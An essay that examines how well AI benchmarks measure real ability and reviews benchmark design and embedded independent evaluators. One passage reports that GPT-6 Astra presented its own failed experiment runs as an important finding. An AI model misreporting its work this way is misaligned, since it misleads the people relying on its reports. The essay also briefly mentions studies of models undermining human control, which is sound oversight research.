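Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that the main problem is who sets the tests. A few well-funded institutions, mostly Western, create the most influential ones. High scores bring money and prestige, and good training data is expensive, so developers have little reason to collect knowledge from Asia, Africa or Latin America if it won't raise their scores. Their models then serve people in those regions less well but are still rated as accurate on the benchmarks.

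Branford and Kraft use the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression, in which many individually reasonable choices can produce an injustice without anyone intending harm. For example, researchers may want to work on a neglected language but find that reviewers and funders reward progress on well-known benchmarks. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that anyone is free to publish a new benchmark, but few benchmarks attract enough attention to matter.

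Branford and Kraft do not measure how much training data developers have left uncollected because of benchmarks. MMLU's heavy dependence on American knowledge supports their premise, and Apple's experiments make their proposed mechanism plausible. They also overstate the AI Act when they write that it requires developers to benchmark high-risk systems. The Act requires these systems to have suitable levels of accuracy and robustness, and it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring them.

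China is a partial counterexample. Its researchers wrote their own tests, and its developers adopted them alongside the American ones. But China had large AI companies and a huge market in one main language. Yoruba and Sinhala speakers have no comparable industry, so even a good test in their languages may have little effect on training unless a large developer competes on it.

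## What do benchmark scores say about real work?

A test may not measure everything its name implies. MMLU stands for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, but part of the score depends on knowing American law. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that can't be observed directly, such as personality.

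"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" presents GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, as a test of reasoning. One problem asks how much Peter pays for 20 popsicles at 25 cents each and 4 ice cream bars at 50 cents each. Suppose one model calculates the answer, $7, while another reproduces it from memory because the problem was in its training data. Both are marked correct, but the second may fail if the number of popsicles changes to 30. If many models answer from memory, the test has low construct validity as a measure of reasoning, even if every question is sound.

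### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how researchers deal with this problem. The team, led from the University of Oxford, started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. The team then used GPT-4o mini to screen out papers that did not test the abilities of language models, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts divided these among themselves and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

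| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to test | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

About half of the benchmarks' definitions (47.8%) concerned ideas that researchers define in different ways, such as "harmlessness". A contested definition is still useful, because it tells readers what the score refers to. It is more worrying that only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with an estimate of uncertainty, because without one readers can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

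Many benchmark makers also used whatever questions were available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that pupils take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model handles large numbers.

The percentages are approximate. Most of the papers had only one expert assessor, and when two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including some that developers quote most often.

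### Finding faulty questions

A carefully defined test can still contain bad questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for them without reading every question. The Stanford team used the results of 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks, and a formula that psychologists call the Rasch model. It gives each test taker an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *z*:

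$$P(\text{right answer})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-z)}}$$

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Greater ability raises that chance on every question, so models that get one question right should also tend to get the others right. A question that strong models fail and weak models pass breaks this pattern and may be flawed.

The researchers calculated how well the results on each question correlated with the results on all the others, then gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 were faulty, or 84%. That is the success rate of the search and says little about how many faulty questions the whole benchmark contains. The faults were of three kinds:

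| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | A safety test called a woman a "bird", and models that wrote about actual birds scored better |
| Wrong answer key | A medical test expected blood lactate to fall during intense exercise |
| Faulty grading | The grading program accepted $7 as the price of Peter's shopping but rejected $7.00 |

Grading caused most of the errors found in a review of GSM8K. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 questions, and people then checked its verdicts. About 30 of the questions had a fault, and in 28 of those the fault came from the grading program. A different grading program could avoid nearly all of these errors with the same questions.

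Correcting a small share of a benchmark's questions can rearrange a ranking. An earlier audit found some GSM8K questions invalid, and the paper gives their share as about 5% in one place and 88 of 997, nearly 9%, in another. At either figure, fixing them could change a score by only a few points, but it moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place, so the models' scores must have been very close together.

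The method relies on the assumption that a benchmark measures a single ability, so a good question about another skill can look faulty. A wrong answer key can also go unnoticed if all the models make the same mistake. The researchers therefore recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, and leave the final decision to experts.

Epoch AI has begun to review whole benchmarks. In eight reviews from October 2026, it rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and found too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

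### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Removing bad questions from a benchmark doesn't show whether a model that scores well can do useful work. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real software, but Epoch AI notes that the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects. It also judges each fix with automatic tests, whereas in real projects experienced programmers called maintainers decide which changes to accept.

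METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had already passed the automatic tests. The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI, and they either accepted each change or asked for more work.

Maintainers are sometimes inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate received an adjusted score of 50%.

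Even on this more generous scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to adopt. Some ignored a project's coding standards, broke code elsewhere or did not really fix the bug.

The test results also didn't reflect a difference in code quality between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of 95 problems and GPT-5 on 61, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

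Automatic tests can be too strict as well as too lenient, and OpenAI's audits had found some that reject working solutions. To see how often this happened, METR showed the maintainers some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid change on only one. The sample was small, and OpenAI had concentrated on harder problems.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their code after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may be different now.

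### Does AI make programmers faster?

Customers may care more about whether AI code saves time than whether it is acceptable straight away. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in their own projects. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown was surprising because the leading models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR now thinks the maintainers' verdicts make it slightly less surprising, because a change that passes the tests may still need a lot of review and fixing.

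That slowdown may not apply to current tools. METR later tried to repeat the trial, but many developers had become unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI. If people withhold the tasks on which AI helps them most, the comparison underestimates AI's benefit. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered the new measurements unreliable.

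### Freelance projects judged by people

Some benchmarks have people judge the finished work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mostly from professionals on the freelance website Upwork. The projects include video games, product designs, buildings and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

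An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Trained reviewers then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers considered detailed marking schemes but found that a design could meet every listed requirement and still look unprofessional. The main score, the "automation rate", is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

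In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the benchmark's projects. By November 2026 the best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This is some of the best evidence that progress on benchmarks extends to useful work. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private, so leaked answers probably don't explain the progress. People grade the work, so an agent can't pass by exploiting a grading program. A developer may well have trained its model on similar commissions, but that would be practice at the work itself.

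Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require conversations with the client, physical work or a long wait for results. The score also counts every project equally, whether it cost $200 or $10,000. The average price was about $630 but the median was only $200, so a small number of expensive projects account for much of the total value. If agents succeed mostly on the cheap ones, the 41.3% of projects they completed could represent a much smaller share of the total value.

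### Why scores on different tests rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In Zhang and colleagues' train-before-test study, a single factor explained most of the variation in scores, even before the models were given equal practice on the tests. This agreement between benchmarks is the strongest argument for taking them seriously. Any one test may have ambiguous questions or a poor grader, but tests with different faults would be unlikely to agree so well unless they also measured something real in common.

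Epoch AI's Capabilities Index builds on that agreement. It treats each benchmark much as the Rasch model treats a question, and estimates the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\text{score}_{m,b}\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's overall capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The calculation finds the values that best fit all the published scores together. This makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks, and the scale continues after older benchmarks become saturated.

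A single overall score hides some differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. Someone choosing a programming assistant by the overall index would have picked the model that was weaker at programming. By late October, Epoch put Fable 5.1 at 166 overall, so a two-point difference is weak evidence anyway.

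High correlation between benchmarks can also be a problem if they are meant to measure different abilities. Psychologists expect a test to agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and to agree less with tests of *other* abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. If a "reasoning" test correlates just as strongly with a test of general knowledge as with another reasoning test, it may measure overall ability well, but it hasn't been shown to measure reasoning specifically.

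The correlation between two tests also depends on which models are compared. Among children aged 3 to 15, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds the correlation is weak. Similarly, comparing small, old models with large, new ones can produce a strong correlation between almost any two tests, but the better of two current models at mathematics may not be better at editing a report.

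Optimisation makes the correlations harder still to interpret. As before, suppose that a score *S* is the sum of ability *A* and everything else, *R*, which here is mostly preparation for the test. If preparation is unrelated to ability, the covariance of two tests is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S_1,S_2)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Cov}(R_1,R_2)$$

Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is its ability, *A*, plus a gain from preparing for that test, *R*₁ or *R*₂. Let all three have a variance of 1, and let the gains be unrelated to ability. If developers prepare for the two tests independently, the scores have a correlation of 0.5. If developers who prepare hard for one test prepare equally hard for the other, the correlation rises to 1, although neither test measures ability any better. This probably happens to some extent, because a company with a large budget can buy practice tasks for every well-known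 benchmark.

Unequal preparation can also make benchmark rankings agree less, as when one developer trains its model for mathematics and another for law. This seems to have been the larger effect in the train-before-test study, where rankings agreed more after the models had equal practice. A common ability therefore probably explains much of the correlation, at least for the fairly small models in that study.

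In either case, agreement among the tests that developers optimise for cannot show how well a model performs on work that none of them covers. Someone has to examine the work to find that out, as METR's maintainers and the freelance reviewers did.

### Are open-ended tasks falling behind?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. Such a gap is plausible because a program that rewards correct answers in training can check a number far more easily than the quality of a research idea. As evidence, the researchers cite their own project, CRUX, which asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

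Epoch's attempt to automate its own work is also evidence of a gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on Epoch's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. They were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needs judgement.

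In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 put too much information in a graphic it designed, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

The work met 65% of the requirements, but Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. Newer models still fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, although the two in the title lead Epoch's Capabilities Index.

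It is much less certain whether the gap is *growing*. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, where a program checks the answers, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Over nearly the same period, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. The difference between them grew from about 3 percentage points to 56.

The growing gap between scores on mathematics and scores on freelance projects may last, or it may only reflect a delay. Benchmark scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. If freelance projects are following the same curve as mathematics about a year later, the gap will widen for a while and then close. Comparing two tests of different difficulty can't show whether the gap will last.

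The freelance results show that models can improve even where a program cannot check the answer. Kapoor and colleagues do not deny this, and the results are less of a challenge to what they do claim, because commissioned work lies somewhere between a mathematics problem and open-ended research. A freelance brief states what the client wants, whereas a researcher has to find a question worth asking and recognise when the answer is wrong.

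METR's data allow a more direct comparison, because maintainers and automatic tests judged the same changes. The pass rate on the automatic tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that held the record when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose faster than the test pass rate.

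To answer this question better, evaluators will need to repeat the same open-ended tasks over several years, including those that models have mastered. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping the task makes sense when looking for what AI still can't do, but it also lowers the models' average score. If Epoch dropped mastered tasks every year, the remaining ones could always seem out of reach, even if AI had already taken over much of its work.

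## Which test designs hold up when developers optimise for them?

A benchmark can stop being useful because models learn to score well without gaining the ability it is meant to measure, or because they become so good that they all score near the top. Designers have tried to prevent this by keeping questions private, renewing them, making them harder as models improve, or drawing tasks at random from a broad pool.

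### Private questions

Keeping a test's questions private stops developers from training on them and keeps the answers from spreading across the web, but developers can still practise on similar tasks. Privacy is also hard to maintain, because an evaluator usually tests a commercial model by sending questions to the developer's own servers, where the developer could record them. A developer may also pay for a test and receive its questions, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

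Keeping a test private also makes its faults harder to find. Because its engineers could read SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, OpenAI could show that about 30% of them were faulty. Outsiders can't check PortBench, the US government's unpublished programming test, in the same way, so they have to trust the people who wrote it.

The unsolved problems in FrontierMath Erdős avoid some of this trade-off because there were no answers to leak when the test began. But few subjects have a supply of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check, and a problem is no longer safe to reuse once someone publishes a solution.

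### Do private tests last longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for features that protect a benchmark from saturation. They studied 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' technical reports and widely cited papers. For each one, they compared the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

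SE is the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. The index *S* is close to 1 when the top five models are too close to separate, and close to 0 when the test still separates them clearly. *S* was at least 0.7 on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which the researchers count as high saturation.

Private tests were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues advise designers not to rely on privacy alone to keep a test useful. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a single test that happened to saturate early or late would change the private group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points.

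Even a larger sample wouldn't show that privacy is useless, because the index measures how close the top scores are, not why. Leaked answers can push scores on a public test towards the top, but models can also reach the top of a private test by getting better. FrontierMath Tier 4 was saturated within 14 months, although most of its problems were private. Privacy still made the final score stronger evidence that models could solve unfamiliar problems.

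Benchmark age and size were most consistently linked to saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although the age trend alone was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the saturation formula, because more questions make the standard error smaller.

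The count of 29 also depends on the researchers' decision to treat a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so that a few huge benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 400 questions and the fifth best scores 85%. The index is 0.79, or high saturation, if the test is counted as 20 questions, but about 0.01 if all 400 are counted, which means the test still separates the models well. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category. Their comparisons between kinds of benchmark are therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

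The researchers found no meaningful difference between multiple-choice and open-ended tests either. Tests written by experts held up better than crowdsourced tests of a similar age, which suggests that difficult, carefully written questions help more than a change of format.

### Questions newer than the model

Evaluators can also write questions after the cutoff date of a model's training data. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LiveBench, which updates its tasks every month using recent information. The model can't have memorised these questions, but it may have seen older material that they reuse, such as old code that reappears in new software projects.

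Even when a benchmark's questions are replaced regularly, developers can practise on similar ones, and scores become harder to compare. Suppose one model scores 70% in June and another scores 74% on new questions in September. The second model may be better, or the September questions may be easier. To find out, the evaluator has to test both models on the same questions, and the older model may no longer be available. Small batches of questions add uncertainty. With 100 questions in a batch, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between these two models.

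Each batch of questions also goes out of date quickly. A question written in September is new to a model whose training data ended in August, but a model trained the following year may have the answer in its training data. The evaluator therefore has to pay for new questions for as long as the test runs.

### Questions that current models get wrong

New questions aren't necessarily harder, so some researchers have tried to make a test keep pace with models by building it from the models' own failures. People look for examples that the current model gets wrong, and the organisers add these to the dataset. Developers train the next model on the larger dataset, and people then look for that model's mistakes. *Dynabench* (2021), which introduced a platform for this kind of work, describes an earlier dataset built over several rounds as a "moving post" for models to aim at. GPT-3 had barely beaten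 random guessing on that earlier dataset.

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved that dynamic benchmarking can help at first and then stall. They assumed that developers can always train a model whose error rate on the current data is at most *ε*, and that people find the model's failures perfectly. If the starting data is similar enough to the data that matters, a majority vote of the models from three rounds has an error rate of order *ε*². If *ε* is 10%, that is 1%, give or take a constant factor.

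More rounds may bring no improvement. Shirali and colleagues constructed cases in which the error rate never falls below *ε*²/8, no matter how many rounds there are. New failures take up part of the data in each round, and a later model can start getting old examples wrong while still meeting the overall error limit.

Wrong labels cause another problem. A model can't learn to predict a random label, so people searching for its failures keep finding mislabelled examples. These can make up a large share of the data, and models trained on it may then do badly on ordinary cases.

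Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process 100 times with CIFAR-10 images and 50 times with SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only examples that an existing model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible, but the error rate still levelled off above zero. A more complicated design runs the three-round process three times and combines the results. It guarantees an error rate of order *ε*³ but requires nine rounds of human work.

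Such benchmarks may not always stall after three rounds. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes an experiment in which paid workers wrote 550 examples in each of 20 rounds. Updated models became harder to fool over time, and the researchers stopped when scores on separate validation data began to level off. The proof still gives organisers a reason to check regularly whether another round is worth its cost.

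### Drawing tasks at random

Even difficult, private and newly written questions cover only the abilities that the evaluator has thought to test. Truong and colleagues examine whether uncertainty about the next test can encourage a developer to train for other useful abilities too. They treat evaluation as a game:

1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer decides what to train its model to do.
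3. The evaluator chooses the tasks, tests the model and publishes the score.

Truong and colleagues model evaluation as a game between an evaluator and a developer. If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing in the game by training for anything else. The researchers prove that no fixed list can guarantee the best model for society when the evaluator doesn't know about every task that matters.

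The incentives change if the evaluator draws one task at random from a private collection. The developer then tries to get the best average score, giving more weight to the tasks it considers more likely. It may even train for something the evaluator has no test for, because it doesn't know which tests are in the collection.

Suppose mathematics, programming and medical advice matter equally, but the evaluator can test only mathematics and programming. The developer has one training budget to divide among the three. If it spends a share *x* on a task, its model scores 100√*x* on that task, so each extra bit of training helps less than the last. If the developer thinks the tasks have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ of appearing, its best share for task *i* is

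$$x_i=\frac{p_i^2}{p_1^2+p_2^2+p_3^2}$$

Before the first random draw, the developer considers all three tasks equally likely and trains for them equally. In the first six rounds, mathematics and programming each come up three times. If the developer counts its starting belief as one past appearance for each task, the totals are now 4, 4 and 1, so it puts the chance of a medical test at one in nine.

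| Situation | Budget for mathematics / programming / medicine | Model's scores | Expected published score | Average on all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator publishes its list of two tasks | 50% / 50% / 0% | 71, 71, 0 | 71 | 47 |
| Random draw, before the first round | 33% / 33% / 33% | 58, 58, 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Random draw, after six rounds | 48% / 48% / 3% | 70, 70, 17 | 70 | 52 |

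Between the first and seventh rounds, the expected published score rises by 12 points while the average across the three useful abilities falls by 6. Someone who saw only the leaderboard would think the model had improved. As more rounds pass without a medical question, the developer's choices get closer to those in the first row, as if the evaluator had published its list.

This example relies on diminishing returns. If the last hour of mathematics training helped as much as the first, the developer would spend its whole budget on the task most likely to be tested. Uncertainty helps only if the developer believes the test might include tasks it would otherwise neglect. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is small when the developer expects to be tested on roughly what people need, but an evaluator can't easily control those expectations.

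Drawing only one task also makes the score very noisy. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, a score from one task will typically be about 20 points away from the model's average. Drawing 16 tasks reduces this to about 5 points, but it also reveals 16 tasks to the developer. The limit that Truong and colleagues prove for the resulting harm grows in proportion to

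$$\frac{m}{m+N}$$

where *m* is the number of tasks drawn so far and *N* is the number that exist. With 400 possible tasks, the limit reaches half its maximum after 25 rounds of 16 tasks, or after 400 rounds of one.

The evaluator can counter this by finding and filling gaps in its test, for example when users report failures that the test missed. Truong and colleagues simulated this with tasks based on 48 models' results on MMLU-Pro. When the evaluator never corrected its selection of tasks, the gap between what the developer trained for and what society needed kept growing. With regular corrections, the gap grew at first and then shrank. An evaluator that makes corrections quickly can safely reveal more tasks in each round and publish more precise scores.

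The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely changing them, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default. Changing tasks more often could be difficult, since HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 new ones in five years. The simulation also involved no real developers, and a company might keep training for the tests its customers follow even if an evaluator occasionally surprised it with another.

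### Who runs the test?

Keeping test questions private or drawing them at random is of little use if the developer controls the test or decides which results to publish. An evaluator with no financial interest in the model is more credible, but may see only the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage is too late, because a model can do harm while a company is using it internally before release. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring, which an outsider can't assess by asking the model questions.

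In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let some outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR would have "employee-like access". Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees received access and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

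In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's pilot projects with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and agreed that its access wasn't comparable to an employee's.

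| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About eleven weeks for its first assessment | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | Some models, including at least one internal one, and selected safety tests and records |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI pays for computation |
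| Limits on publication | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removals, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

Transluce can ask for more access during its stay, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months studying OpenAI's models during training, testing and internal use. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and they too may publicly explain the limits of their work.

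Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's first results, which were informative even though the report was redacted. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, but it was only 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

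Readers can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's inability to veto reports therefore seems to matter in practice. But even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the company for access if it wants to do another review.

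### Giving developers something worth optimising for

Developers will train for influential tests whatever evaluators do, so a benchmark can direct their effort towards something useful. Penalties for wrong answers, for example, give them a reason to make models guess less. It is much harder to show that a new benchmark led to an improvement that wouldn't have happened anyway. The best-documented case comes from image recognition.

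According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, model designs developed on ImageNet ranked in the same order on ImageNot, and each one's relative improvement over earlier designs carried over too. ImageNot matches only ImageNet's size and number of categories, so the gains should have shrunk or disappeared if researchers had merely adapted their designs to ImageNet's pictures.

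Years of work on ImageNet therefore produced designs that also learned better from other pictures. The experiment trained each design again on ImageNot, so it doesn't show that a network already trained on ImageNet would work well there without further training. It also can't show how quickly researchers would have found the same designs without the contest.

ImageNet's contestants all had the same training images, so they had to design better models to raise their scores. Developers of language models can often raise a score more easily by training models for a particular test. Evaluators can make that training more useful by choosing tasks that are valuable in themselves, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.
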